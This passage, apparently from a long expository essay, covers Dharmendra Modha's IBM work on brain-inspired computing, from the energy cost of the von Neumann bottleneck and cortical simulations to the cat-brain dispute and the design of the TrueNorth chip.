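# Dharmendra Modha's views on machine intelligence and brain-inspired computing

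## Modha's career and the two kinds of computing he compares

Dharmendra S. Modha is a computer scientist who for 22 years led IBM's research on brain-inspired computing, the design of computers that borrow principles of the brain's organisation without copying a brain. He earned a first degree in computer science at IIT Bombay and a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering at the University of California, San Diego, and joined IBM's Almaden research laboratory in California in 1997. In *About Me*, he dates the founding of the brain-inspired project to 16 July 2004. IBM made him an IBM Fellow, its highest technical honour, in 2014. In *False Positives and False Negatives*, an essay on errors in decisions, Modha (2026) writes that he and his colleagues got three chips right the first time they were manufactured: Golden Gate, TrueNorth and NorthPole. He left IBM in July 2026 and started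 a company in August. He has disclosed almost nothing about the company, and the full text of his blog post announcing it is "Nothing to see here."

Before 2004 Modha worked on ordinary computing. He designed caching algorithms, which choose the data a storage system keeps in fast memory, and codes for disk drives. *R&D Magazine*'s profile of him, *The Day that Changed Everything for Cognitive Computing Pioneer Dharmendra Modha* (2017), describes a year of reflection in which he looked for a project that could change computing, even one with "maybe just a sliver of chance of working". IBM began funding his project in 2006. His team first simulated the cerebral cortex on supercomputers and then turned to chips.

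Much of the money came from the American military. Modha puts the total at more than $225 million since 2008, from the Department of Defense (now the Department of War) through its research agency DARPA, its office for research and engineering, and the Air Force Research Laboratory. The Department of Energy and commercial customers also contributed. Older biographies give smaller running totals. The Krell Institute's *Dharmendra S. Modha* lists $53.5 million from DARPA, and IBM Research's *Dharmendra Modha* lists about $150 million from all outside sources. None of these lists of funders includes IBM, so the full cost was presumably higher.

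Modha described the TrueNorth chip in terms of its funder's target. DARPA's programme, SyNAPSE (Systems of Neuromorphic Adaptive Plastic Scalable Electronics), sought hardware similar to a mammalian brain in form and function, and it set a target in neurons. When the team published TrueNorth, Modha (2014) announced in *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind* that it had delivered "on the DARPA SyNAPSE metric" of one million neurons. A neuron count, unlike a count of operations per second, invites comparison with animals. His more recent claims, about NorthPole, use measures of energy and delay, which matter to people who buy hardware for AI.

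### How an ordinary computer multiplies two numbers

The design that Modha wants to get beyond takes its name from the mathematician John von Neumann, who described it in 1945. A von Neumann computer has a processor and a separate memory, and the memory holds both the data and the program's instructions. Inside the processor, a control unit interprets the instructions, an arithmetic unit does the sums, and a few registers hold the numbers in immediate use. To multiply two numbers, the simplest machine of this kind goes through these steps:

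1. The control unit asks the memory for the next instruction, which reads: load the number at address 100 into register A.
2. The control unit sends out address 100, and the number travels from there to register A.
3. Another load instruction arrives, and the number at address 101 travels to register B.
4. A third instruction arrives: multiply A by B. The arithmetic unit does so and leaves the product in a register.
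5. A fourth instruction arrives: store the result. The product travels back to the memory.

That makes seven transfers (four instructions, two numbers and one result) for a single multiplication. In 1977, John Backus, who led the creation of the programming language Fortran at IBM, named the connection between processor and memory the von Neumann bottleneck. The term now refers to the limit this traffic puts on both speed and energy. The AIP's *Addressing the memory bottleneck with in-memory computing* (2023) explains that the processor cannot start until the data and instructions reach it. A faster arithmetic unit therefore does little for a program held up at the connection.

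### What it costs to fetch a weight

Neural networks make the problem acute because they consist largely of multiplications by stored numbers, called weights. An artificial neural network is a program built from layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) models the energy use of AI hardware from published measurements of its components. For Nvidia's A100, a graphics processor (GPU) that data centres use for AI, it uses figures of 0.70 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for one 16-bit arithmetic operation in the chip's matrix circuits and 104.88 picojoules for moving one byte in from off-chip memory.

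A unit with two inputs, 2 and 3, and two weights, 0.5 and −1, outputs 0.5 × 2 + (−1) × 3 = −2. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes, so fetching each weight uses about 210 picojoules. Multiplying it by an input and adding the product to the running sum takes two operations, which use 1.4 picojoules. If the inputs are already on the chip, fetching both weights uses about 420 picojoules and computing with them uses 2.8, a ratio of 150 to 1.

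The same calculation applies to a language model, which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and uses all its weights for each token, at least in the common "dense" designs. For a model with 7 billion weights, which take up 14 gigabytes, the A100 would use about 1.5 joules per token to fetch the weights and about 0.01 joules for useful arithmetic. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) does this calculation for LPDDR5, a low-power memory, and gets 2.24 joules per token. Fetching also limits speed. The A100's memory delivers about 2 terabytes a second, so reading 14 gigabytes takes 7 thousandths of a second, and a single user could get no more than about 145 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic.

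Other published figures vary, but they also show that memory access uses far more energy than arithmetic. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for a 64-bit memory access on an older generation of chips, or 325 to 650 picojoules per 16 bits. For arithmetic on chips of the same generation, *Quantized Neural Networks* (2016) lists 1.1 picojoules for a 16-bit multiplication and 0.4 for an addition. The resulting ratio is somewhere between 200 and 450. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) gives lower figures for both memory, at about 5 picojoules a bit, and arithmetic, at about 0.15 picojoules an operation, for a ratio near 270.

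These ratios somewhat overstate the gap in a working GPU because they count only useful arithmetic. The A100's matrix circuits process numbers in fixed-size blocks, and when the chip serves few users, most of each block is zeros. Karfakis and colleagues found that the chip can then perform up to 64 times as many operations as the task needs, but this padding and the related on-chip traffic accounted for at most about a fifth of the energy used by the chip's activity.

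Switching a memory cell takes not much more energy than switching a logic circuit, according to IEEE Solid-State Circuits Magazine (2015). Most of the energy goes into carrying data between the cell and the outside, especially from one chip to another. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* gives figures consistent with this: storing a bit takes about a hundredth of a picojoule, while an access takes 500 times as much. Moving the weights closer to the arithmetic therefore saves energy. This is the firmest part of the case for a different architecture, and it rests on electrical engineering rather than any view about brains.

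### How ordinary computers soften the bottleneck

Engineers have worked around the bottleneck for decades, mainly with caches, which are small, fast memories on the processor chip that keep recently used data. *Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives 10 to 100 picojoules for reading 64 bits from a cache, depending on its size, far less than reading them from main memory takes. On the A100, reading a weight takes about 75 picojoules from the large shared cache and about 25 from the small memories beside the arithmetic circuits, and even the lower figure is 18 times the energy needed to use the weight.

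A cache helps only if the program needs the same data again before other data replace it. The A100's large cache holds 40 megabytes, and the 7-billion-weight model is 350 times that size. By the time the processor needs the first weight again for the next token, other weights have replaced it. As a result, according to Patel and Singh, the chip loads each weight, uses it once, and leaves much of its arithmetic capacity idle.

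The second remedy is to serve many users together. If 32 people are waiting for a token from the same model, one fetch of a weight serves all of them, and the energy per use falls from 210 picojoules to under 7. At about 150 users, the fetch takes no more energy than the arithmetic. But each user also adds a key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for the text so far. The chip must read this cache again for every token, and users with different texts cannot share it. In Patel and Singh's figures for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, the cache would reach 17.2 gigabytes for a text of 128,000 tokens, more than the 16 gigabytes of the weights. Larger groups also tend to make each user wait longer.

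How much the bottleneck matters therefore depends on how many people share a machine and how fast each wants an answer. Karfakis and colleagues modelled 144 GPUs serving a large language model with a minimum speed for each user, and adjusted the software settings for each hardware upgrade. Doubling the speed of arithmetic saved more energy per token than doubling the memory bandwidth (31% versus 26%), because faster arithmetic allowed larger groups of users to share each fetch from memory. A claim that a chip beats a GPU by some factor means little unless it states the number of users and the delay used in the comparison.

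### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a brain cell that signals with spikes, brief electrical pulses that happen either in full or not at all. Each spike travels along the neuron's output fibre to junctions called synapses, where the signal passes to other neurons. Synapses differ in strength, and some push the receiving neuron towards firing while others hold it back. In the simplest models, the receiving neuron adds up these effects over a short time and fires its own spike if the sum crosses a threshold. *R&D Magazine*'s profile gives round numbers for the human brain: 100 billion neurons, 100 trillion synapses, and between five and 50 spikes per neuron each second. Neurons are very slow by the standards of electronics, and the brain compensates by having enormous numbers of them work at once.

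The weights in an artificial network loosely imitate synaptic strengths, so the earlier example applies here too. If a neuron has one synapse of strength 0.5 and another of strength −1, a spike arriving at the first gives the neuron a push of 0.5. The 0.5 doesn't have to be fetched from elsewhere, because the strength is a physical property of the junction the spike passes through. The synapse both stores the number and applies it, and in this sense a brain keeps memory and computation in the same place. To a first approximation, a synapse does nothing when no spike reaches it.

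Communication still uses resources in the brain, because spikes have to travel, some along fibres that run from one side to the other. The much larger store of synaptic strengths, about a thousand per neuron by the profile's numbers, stays in place.

Engineers call hardware neuromorphic when its structure or its signalling resembles that of a nervous system. The University of Edinburgh's *Neuromorphic Computing* defines the word by structure, applying it to designs that mesh computation and memory, as neurons and synapses do. Others reserve it for chips that communicate by spikes. Popular Science's *New Computer Chip Modeled on a Living Brain Can Learn and Remember* quotes Modha claiming both kinds of resemblance for his 2011 prototypes, which combined memory with processors and worked only when an event occurred. The broader sense includes chips that have no spikes, and much of the disagreement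 over whether a given machine is "like a brain" comes from switching between the two senses.

### Training and inference

A neural network gets its weights by training. The computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect that error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. If raising a weight of 0.5 would increase the error at a rate of 2, and the step size is 0.01, the new weight is 0.5 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.48. Training repeats these steps over many examples. Inference means using the trained network to get outputs, without changing the weights.

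Training and inference make different demands on hardware. Training constantly rewrites the weights and needs extra memory for intermediate results and adjustments. For inference, if the chip has room, a designer can load the weights once next to the circuits that use them and leave them there. Inference is therefore better suited than training to a machine with memory and computation side by side. It is also the larger market. Training happens once, as *TokenPowerBench* (2025) observes, whereas inference uses energy every time the model runs. The consultancy Gartner expects inference to occupy more than 80% of data-centre accelerators by 2028.

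An animal's brain learns with the same synapses it is using. In the Niskanen Center's *AI psychology with Jack Lindsey*, Lindsey, a neuroscientist who now studies language models, describes how molecular rules change the strengths of an animal's synapses as a result of its experience. A chip that only runs networks trained elsewhere can't learn this way, no matter how closely its layout follows the brain's.

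### Three questions

Modha's statements since 2004 bear on three questions, one of which is what an engineer should learn from the brain. Possible lessons include how it learns, its use of spikes as signals, the small circuits that may repeat across the cortex, and the fact that it keeps memory beside computation. Modha set out to find the brain's algorithms, but by 2025 he gave more weight to the mathematics of a chip's architecture than to neuroscience.

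Words such as "neuron" and "synapse" in a chip's specification make it easy to assume that the chip is a brain, and Modha has repeatedly had to explain what he does and does not mean by them.

According to Jack Clark's summary of a 2017 interview, O'Reilly's *Dharmendra Modha*, the von Neumann architecture will not provide massive parallelism, fault tolerance or low power for machine intelligence. Only the power problem follows directly from the energy needed to fetch a weight. Yet Modha told *R&D Magazine* in the same period that the aim was always to "complement today's computers". The two statements are compatible if he objects to ordinary computers only for particular jobs, such as recognising what is in a camera image, and not for payrolls and spreadsheets, which they already handle well.

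## 2006 to 2011: simulating the cortex to find the brain's algorithms

Between 2006 and 2011, Modha's team looked for the brain's algorithms by simulating networks of neurons on supercomputers. Modha called the programme cognitive computing. Its aim was a single mechanism, inspired by the mind, for perceiving, acting and reasoning, instead of a separate program for each ability. He and five colleagues explained the reasoning in an August 2011 paper, *Cognitive Computing*. In a 2011 blog post titled *Communications of the ACM*, Modha wrote that the goal was to "discover, demonstrate, and deliver the brain's core algorithms".

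### Why start from the brain

The paper first observes that the brain already does what engineers want a machine to do, so at least one solution exists. It then quotes the philosopher Patricia Churchland and the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who held that a mental task has so many conceivable solutions that theorists can hardly find the right one without facts about the brain. Each fact narrows the search. For example, an adult brain has only about a millionth of the synapses needed to connect every neuron to every other, which rules out fully connected designs.

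Such facts help only if the engineer knows which matter for thinking and which merely keep cells alive. The paper says the trick is to tell these apart, but offers no test for doing so. A machine also may not need the brain's solution. The large language models of the 2020s came mostly from training very large networks on text, with little new help from neuroscience.

The paper bases the hope of finding something compact on a hypothesis about the cerebral cortex, the sheet of tissue a few millimetres thick at the surface of the brain. The cortex has six layers, and most connections between them run vertically, forming columns hundredths or tenths of a millimetre wide. According to the hypothesis, a small circuit, called the canonical microcircuit, repeats across the whole sheet, with variations for vision, hearing or movement. If so, an engineer would have to understand only one circuit instead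 of a different one for every ability.

Some evidence supports this idea. In developing ferrets, researchers rerouted the visual pathways to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, and it came to process visual input. Apes have much larger brains than rodents but do not devote a proportionately larger share of their genome to them, which suggests that fairly short instructions build the cortex by repetition. Neither observation settles the matter. The ferret cortex, for example, might have adapted because its learning rules are flexible, whatever its wiring. Modha and his colleagues acknowledged that no one knew the microcircuit's exact form or had demonstrated its role in computation. They would also need the rules by which experience adjusts the circuit.

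### Point neurons

Anyone who simulates a brain has to decide how much of each cell to include. A model with too little detail leaves the interesting part unexplained, while one with too much wastes computing power and becomes as hard to understand as the brain. The 2011 paper acknowledges that nobody can know the right level in advance, and it chooses a level of detail between the abstract networks used in AI and simulations that track the chemistry of each cell.

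The team chose the point neuron, a model neuron with no spatial structure. A very simple version has only one changing number, its voltage. Suppose the voltage loses a tenth of its value every millisecond and the neuron fires when it reaches 1. An incoming spike adds 0.5. If another spike adds 0.6 a millisecond later, the voltage is 0.45 + 0.6 = 1.05, and the neuron fires. If the second spike comes five milliseconds after the first, the first spike's contribution has decayed to about 0.3, so the voltage reaches only 0.9 and the neuron does not fire. The team's models were somewhat richer (they could, for instance, fire less readily after a burst of activity), but they too treated the cell as a single compartment. A real neuron receives its inputs on a branching tree, and their effect can depend on where they arrive.

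The simulated synapses could learn through a rule called spike-timing dependent plasticity. A synapse from neuron A to neuron B grows stronger if A tends to fire just before B, and weaker if A tends to fire just after. Unlike the training of an artificial network, the rule needs no teacher or measure of error.

### Would the right spikes be enough?

To justify working at the level of spikes, the paper claims that a simulation is a sufficient simulation of the brain's computation if it reproduces the brain's pattern of spikes over time. In the thought experiment behind this claim, the simulation would have to predict the timing of every spike in the brain, in response to any stimulus and in any context. Reproducing the spikes from a single afternoon would not be enough, because a recording could do that without computing anything.

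The claim is hard to deny on this reading. Spikes carry signals in from the eyes and out to the muscles, so a simulation that reproduced them all correctly would presumably see and move as the animal does. The paper reports two objections, both about whether spikes are the right level to work at.

Researchers who prefer more abstract models think the details of spiking are irrelevant to the principles of cognition and hide the algorithms. A perfect simulation could be as hard to understand as the brain itself, and the team wanted algorithms it could put in a machine. The paper gives this objection some support by noting that the information in spikes seems to lie mostly in how often a neuron fires and less in the precise timing.

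Other researchers accept that the right spikes would be enough, but doubt that anyone can get them without simulating the neuron's branches, ion concentrations and protein shapes. This is a stronger objection to using point neurons, because the thought experiment shows what would follow if a model produced the right spikes but gives no reason to expect that a point neuron would produce them. The paper replies that few researchers dispute that neurons are the basic cells of computation and that spikes are their messages. That is a sensible reason to begin with spikes, but it doesn't settle how much biological detail the simulation needs to generate them.

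### From a mouse to a cat

The team's simulator, C2, took advantage of how slowly neurons fire. Modha (2007), in *FAQs and Summary*, explained that C2 updated every neuron at each time step, usually one millisecond, but updated a synapse only when the neuron on either side of it fired. If neurons fire once a second on average, each synapse needs two updates a second instead of 1,000. Synapses still accounted for most of the computation, because each neuron had thousands of them.

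In *Towards real-time, mouse-scale cortical simulations*, Modha (2007) announced the first large run, with as many neurons as one hemisphere of a mouse's cortex. The table lists this run and later ones. The figures for the full mouse-scale model come from *Scaling, Stability, and Synchronization in Mouse-sized (and Larger) Cortical Simulations* (Ananthanarayanan and Modha, 2007), and the rest come from *Archives for 2009* (Modha, 2009).

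| Scale of the model | Date | Neurons | Synapses | Computer's memory | Time to simulate one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of a mouse | December 2006 | 8 million | 50 billion | 1 TB | 10 seconds |
| Mouse | February 2007 | 16 million | 131 billion | 4 TB | 7 seconds |
| Rat | April 2007 | 56 million | 448 billion | 8 TB | 10 seconds |
| 1% of a human | March 2009 | 200 million | 2 trillion | 32 TB | 100 to 1,000 seconds |
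| Cat | November 2009 | 1.62 billion | 8.61 trillion | 144 TB | 100 to 1,000 seconds |

The animal names refer to the size of the models. In the mouse-scale model, the team divided the neurons into 32,768 groups of 500 and connected each group to 100 others chosen at random. Ananthanarayanan and Modha wrote that this network was "not intended to capture detailed anatomy of the mouse brain". They wanted to know whether activity in so large a network would stay stable, and found that it could die away, continue at a steady level, or spread as an avalanche. When outside stimulation was rare, a small increase in the maximum strength of a synapse could shift the activity directly from dying away to spreading as an avalanche.

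For a cat, the 2011 paper starts from a cortex of almost a billion neurons and more than six trillion synapses. C2 used about 16 bytes of memory for each synapse. If each neuron needs an update every millisecond and fires once a second, the requirements are:

- Memory: 6 trillion synapses × 16 bytes = 96 trillion bytes, or 96 terabytes (TB).
- Neuron updates: 1 billion neurons × 1,000 = 1 trillion a second.
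- Messages: 6 trillion synapses × 1 spike a second = 6 trillion a second.

Dawn, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 147,456 processors and 144 TB of memory, enough for 9 trillion synapses at 16 bytes each. A cat-scale network would fill about two-thirds of that memory. The largest run had 8.61 trillion synapses, which took about 138 TB. IBM announced rounder figures of 1 billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses, although 10 trillion synapses would need 160 TB. IBM may have chosen these figures because of DARPA, which was paying for work towards a chip with a million neurons and 10 billion synapses. Modha pointed out in his post that 1,000 such chips would match the round figures.

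The simulations fit in memory but ran slower than real time. In its post, the team reports a speed of 1/83 of real time for its latest results and a general range of 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time. The simulations were slow partly because they used a finer clock, with ten ticks per millisecond, which multiplied the number of neuron updates by ten.

The cat-scale model was also more realistic than the mouse-scale one. It included the thalamus, which relays signals to and from the cortex, and much of its wiring followed statistics from a detailed study of the cat's cortex. When the team delivered a stimulus, activity travelled from the thalamus to layers four and six of the cortex and then to layers two, three and five, with delays that matched those measured in animals. The network also produced rhythms at frequencies common in real cortex, 8 to 12 cycles a second and above 30. In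 a demonstration, the researchers used the IBM logo as the stimulus and filmed the activity spreading, though Modha noted that the simulator was not learning the logo. These results suggest that simple neurons with roughly the right wiring can reproduce some of the cortex's large-scale behaviour. The network had no task to perform, so the results don't show whether it was computing anything useful.

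### A map of the monkey's long-distance wiring

Columns and layers describe local wiring, but the brain also has long fibres that connect distant regions. To map these, the team used anatomical studies published over half a century. Researchers had injected tracers into the brains of macaque monkeys to see which regions were connected, and a public database called CoCoMac had collected the results. Modha and his IBM colleague Raghavendra Singh merged the findings of 410 papers into a single network. Modha (2010) writes in *Breaking News* that the network has 383 regions and 6,602 connections, nearly three times as many connections as the largest earlier attempt.

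Modha and Singh found a tightly connected core through which most of the network communicates with itself. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, ranked as especially central by a method much like the one a search engine uses to rank web pages. They also counted each region's connections and found that the monkey's brain looked more like an airline network, in which every route takes resources and no hub can grow without limit, than like the web, where a few sites have enormous numbers of links. Modha expected this finding to help route messages between chips.

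He also suggested that the core might be at the heart of higher cognition and "even consciousness". That goes well beyond the data, which record the existence and direction of connections but not the signals they carry. Neuroscientists outside IBM later used the map to study how the brain's most connected regions link to one another. Of the team's work in these years, the map depends least on whether point neurons are good models.

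### The fight over the cat

IBM announced the cat-scale run on 18 November 2009. The neuroscientist Henry Markram then wrote to IBM's chief technology officer, Bernard Meyerson, and called the work a hoax. *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam* (Burt, 2009) dates his letter to five days after the announcement. Markram led the Blue Brain project in Lausanne, which was simulating neurons in great detail on its own IBM supercomputer. He copied the letter to reporters, and the GitHub user jbenet (2012) later posted the text.

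Much of Markram's letter is abuse, but he also makes technical objections. He wrote that the model's neurons were points, without branches or detailed ion channels (the pores that produce a cell's electrical signals), and that its synapses were trivial. Anyone with a big enough computer could easily simulate a billion interacting points, he said, and his own group had run tens of millions of them as a test before buying its machine. He said that existing simulators could do what C2 did, and he considered the result less complex than an ant's brain. He also mocked the way the model used spike-timing dependent plasticity, a rule he said he had discovered. The team's 2007 report does cite a paper by Markram for the rule.

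Markram was right about the neurons, and Modha had said much the same two years earlier. Modha answered "No" to the question of whether the rat-scale model was a rat brain, called any simulation a kind of cartoon, and wrote that biophysical realism was not the team's focus. In his post on the cat-scale run, he noted that it "does not chase the rat". IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) reported that he corrected every journalist who interviewed him, saying it was a cat-scale simulation, not a cat brain. This is about as close as he came to answering Markram publicly. IBM stood by the work and gave the paper an internal prize in July 2010, as Modha recorded in *IBM's Pat Goldberg Memorial Best Paper Award* (2010).

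IBM's publicity was less careful than Modha's answers. The press release, *Computer Based on Insights From The Brain Moves Closer to Reality* (2009), called the simulation "near real-time", although it ran at least 83 times slower than real time. It also described progress towards a computer that "simulates and emulates" the brain's abilities for sensation, perception and cognition. A reader could easily have taken this as a claim about more than the number of neurons.

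Markram's case against the computing was weaker. Ben Chandler, a doctoral student at Boston University, told IEEE Spectrum that he doubted other neural simulators could handle 147,000 processors or 144 TB of memory, and he was impressed by how evenly C2 had spread the work. His university was working for IBM's competitors in the same DARPA programme, so he had little reason to flatter IBM. The paper had also won the Gordon Bell Prize, which rewards achievements in supercomputing, in a special category for new techniques that improved performance on a real application (Vu, 2009, *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner*). The prize is good evidence that the software was an advance, but it isn't evidence that the model resembled a cat's brain.

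Neuroscientists who compared the two projects criticised both. Sejnowski (2010), whose earlier work with Churchland supplied part of Modha's rationale, placed Modha's project at the extreme of simplicity and Markram's at the extreme of realism. In Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*, he wrote that both simulations looked far more like sleep rhythms or epilepsy than like a cat's behaviour, because neither had senses or muscles. He thought researchers could learn from Modha's work how to program very large machines, and from Markram's how to combine many levels of detail. He wanted the two to compare their models directly, to learn how much brain function the simpler neurons lose.

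Sebastian Seung, a neuroscientist who studies the brain's wiring, thought Markram had cast doubt on his own project, Blue Brain, as well as on Modha's work. In a book excerpt published by Scientific American, *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, Seung argued that anyone can solve a huge number of equations and say the result is like a brain. Blue Brain had no clear criterion of success either. Its neurons were more realistic than Modha's, but nobody had mapped the connections of the cortex neuron by neuron, so Markram's team had to assume that neurons connect at random wherever their branches touch. Seung's criticism seems to me the most serious because it applies at any level of detail. Without a test that a simulation could fail, adding neurons or making them more realistic doesn't count as progress towards a brain.

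The 2011 paper made more modest claims for the simulations than the publicity did. Modha and his colleagues did not expect cognition to emerge spontaneously from them. They hoped to use C2 to state and test theories of neural computation, and they compared it to a linear accelerator, which physicists use to study particles. The comparison slightly overstates what the simulator can do. An accelerator collides real particles, so its results can contradict a physicist's theory, whereas a simulation works out the consequences of its programmers' assumptions. Those consequences can still be surprising, as the avalanches were, but checking them against a brain takes separate experiments on animals.

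### A human-scale simulation within a decade

With the cat-scale run, the team forecast that a human-scale simulation in near real time might become possible in 2019. It would need 4 petabytes (4,000 TB) of memory and a computer capable of more than one exaflop, or a billion billion operations a second. The estimate follows from the Dawn run, which simulated a network 4.5% of the size of the human cortex. Dividing Dawn's 144 TB of memory by 0.045 gives 3.2 petabytes. Dawn did half a million billion operations a second and was 83 times too slow, so multiplying its speed by 83 and dividing by 0.045 gives about 0.9 exaflops.

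Two years earlier, Modha had estimated the same 3.2 petabytes of memory but only 0.037 exaflops, about a twenty-fifth of the later figure. He had extrapolated from a rat-scale simulation that ran about ten times slower than real time and used coarser time steps. The memory estimate stayed the same because it depends mainly on the number of synapses. The speed estimate depended heavily on what the team chose to simulate, and more realistic neurons would have raised it again.

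By 2011 the tone was more confident, and the paper called human-scale simulations "inevitable within a decade". The forecast was about scale, which did increase quickly. In 2012 the team simulated 137 trillion synapses, though the simulation ran 1,542 times slower than real time. *10¹⁴* (Wong, Preissl and colleagues, 2012) said the model was not a biologically realistic brain. Sejnowski had already warned that even a successful human-scale simulation would at best resemble a baby's brain, "or perhaps a psychotic one".

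After its forecast, the paper warned that such a simulation might need many orders of magnitude more power and space than a brain. It called this the bad news and attributed it to the differences between brains and von Neumann machines. The ugly news was that the brain's core algorithms, which the whole programme aimed to find, were "as yet undiscovered".

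## 2011 to 2019: a computer inspired by the brain, not a copy of it

Modha and his colleagues ended their 2011 paper on the search for the brain's algorithms by arguing for a new kind of computer, contrasting the brain with a von Neumann machine point by point.

| | Traditional von Neumann computer | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | Digital | Partly analog, partly digital |
| Timing | A clock keeps the circuits in step | Each part acts when its inputs arrive |
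| Order of work | Serial | Parallel |
| Control | Central | Distributed |
| Speed of each part | Fast | Slow |
| Wiring | Fixed | Reconfigurable |
| Purpose | General | Specialised |
| Faults | Brittle | Tolerant |
| Memory | The program asks for data by address, and data sit apart from computation | No explicit addresses, and the line between data and computation blurs |

Only the last row concerns what defines a von Neumann machine. The others describe how engineers have usually built one, though they have often built it differently. Dawn, for example, ran the cat-scale simulation on many thousands of processors in parallel. In one row the ordinary computer has the advantage, since a general-purpose machine can do jobs its designers never thought of. The memory row has the best support, because of the energy it takes to fetch a weight.

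### Twelve gigawatts against twenty watts

In his August 2014 post announcing the TrueNorth chip, Modha wrote that a computer running a human-scale simulation in real time would need 12 gigawatts, while a brain needs 20 watts.

The estimate comes from the team's 2012 simulation of 137 trillion synapses, which ran 1,542 times slower than real time. Wong and colleagues used all 1,572,864 processor cores of Sequoia, another Lawrence Livermore supercomputer. Sequoia drew 7,890 kilowatts, according to the TOP500 (2012) ranking of supercomputers. If 1,542 Sequoias could share the work perfectly and so run the simulation in real time, they would draw 1,542 × 7.89 megawatts, or about 12.2 gigawatts, some 600 million times the power of a brain. Perfect sharing is an optimistic assumption, so the true figure might be higher.

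The arithmetic is correct, but it compares a brain with a loose imitation of one. A person's 20 watts power seeing, walking and remembering, and the network on Sequoia did none of these. Wong and colleagues simulated 2.084 billion neurosynaptic cores, the repeated units of IBM's chips, each of which holds artificial neurons and their synapses. They wired the cores according to the team's map of the macaque brain. The network had about 530 billion neurons, more than five times as many as a human brain, so only its synapse count was on a human scale.

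Imitating one machine with another nearly always wastes energy. If a person takes ten seconds to multiply two numbers, their brain uses 200 joules at 20 watts. An Nvidia A100 uses about 420 picojoules to fetch two numbers from memory and multiply them, by the figures given earlier, so the brain uses nearly 500 billion times as much energy. This doesn't mean that brains are badly designed, because a person doing arithmetic is using the brain to imitate a calculator.

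A fairer test would run the same network on two machines. A rough version is possible because Modha wrote that the Compass simulator and the TrueNorth chip matched each other spike for spike. The Sequoia network would fill about 509,000 TrueNorth chips. Modha was planning a rack of 4,096 chips that would draw about 4 kilowatts, or roughly one watt per chip. At that rate, the whole network would need about half a megawatt. Nobody has built such a machine, but the calculation suggests that hardware designed for this kind of network could run it on about 1/24,000 of the power that Sequoia-style computers would need, though that is still 25,000 times as much as a brain uses.

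Modha attributed the brain's advantage to its biological material and its architecture. His team could do little about the material, so it worked on the architecture and tried to minimise the product of power, area and delay in silicon that factories could already make.

### From an input spike to an output spike

The team's first hardware, in August 2011, was a pair of prototype cores with 256 neurons each. According to Popular Science, one had 262,144 programmable synapses and the other had 65,536 synapses that could learn. Modha called this core "worm-scale" and said the hypothesis of a canonical microcircuit had inspired it. The team borrowed the hypothesis's idea of repeating one unit many times but did not copy the circuit itself. By 2014 the engineers had cut the core's area 15-fold and its power use 100-fold, and they put 4,096 cores on one chip, four times as many as they had promised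 DARPA.

Each core has 256 input lines and 256 neurons, with a synapse wherever a line crosses a neuron. Esser, Merolla and colleagues (2016), in *Convolutional Networks for Fast, Energy-Efficient Neuromorphic Computing*, describe what happens to a spike:

1. The spike arrives on one of the core's input lines.
2. Each synapse along the line is switched on or off, and the spike affects only the neurons whose synapse is on.
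3. The line belongs to one of four types. Each neuron has a table of four whole numbers between −255 and 255, and the line's type determines which of them the neuron uses as the strength.
4. At every tick, normally a thousandth of a second, the neuron updates its running total V.
5. If V reaches the threshold, the neuron sends out a spike and resets. A router carries the spike to one input line on one core, which can be anywhere in the system.

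The update in step 4 is V(t+1) = V(t) + Σ xᵢ(t)wᵢ + L, where xᵢ is 1 if a spike arrived on line i and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is the strength of the synapse, and L is a constant called the leak. For example, a neuron might start at 0 and have a threshold of 4, a leak of −1, and strengths of 3 for type 1 and −2 for type 2. In the first tick, spikes arrive on two type 1 lines and one type 2 line, and the total becomes 3 + 3 − 2 − 1 = 3. In the next tick, one more type 1 spike raises it to 3 + 3 − 1 = 5, and the neuron fires.

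Across the chip this makes 1,048,576 neurons and 268 million synapses, which IBM rounds to one million and 256 million. In its published tests, the chip used 70 milliwatts. The synaptic strengths never leave the core, and a single spike sent to a core can affect up to 256 neurons. The tables also save memory, since each synapse needs only one bit to record whether it is on. But each neuron is limited to four strengths and one destination for its spikes, so a neuron that has to reach two cores must be duplicated.

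Modha gave TrueNorth's efficiency as 46 billion synaptic operations per second per watt, or about 22 picojoules per operation. The A100 uses about 210 picojoules to fetch one weight for a single user, but under 7 per user when 32 users share the fetch. The comparison is rough because the chips come from different generations and a TrueNorth operation is much simpler. Still, the figures fit the uses Modha had in mind, such as phones, robots and sensors, where a single stream of data needs an immediate response and no other users can share the fetch.

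TrueNorth matched the 2011 list in being parallel, distributed, slow and reconfigurable, and in keeping memory beside computation. It remained fully digital. Modha wrote that it "has no clock", by which he seems to have meant that no fast clock drives all the circuits, since the neurons do keep time by the slow tick. The biggest omission was learning. One of the 2011 prototypes could learn, and DARPA's programme had "adaptive" and "plastic" in its name, but in 2014 Modha listed on-chip learning as something for a future generation.

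### Programming without a program

TrueNorth's programmer chooses which synapses are on, fills in the tables, sets the leaks and thresholds, and decides where each neuron sends its spikes, rather than writing a list of instructions for the chip to step through. Modha said that translating a conventional language such as C++ for the chip was like using a hammer on a screw.

The team therefore wrote its own tools. Compass let people develop applications and check the chip's logic long before the factory delivered any chips. Modha offered a $1,000 bottle of champagne to anyone who found a bug in the design, and nobody claimed it. HPCwire's *Brainy IBM Chip Packs One Million Neuron Punch* (2014) dates the team's programming language to 2013. Programmers using it combine corelets, which are reusable descriptions of parts of a network, into larger ones. IBM also ran a training camp for universities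 and government agencies. The tools and training made the chip usable, but anyone who wanted to try it first had to learn a new way of programming, whereas GPUs already had a large body of software for neural networks.

### What Modha disclaimed

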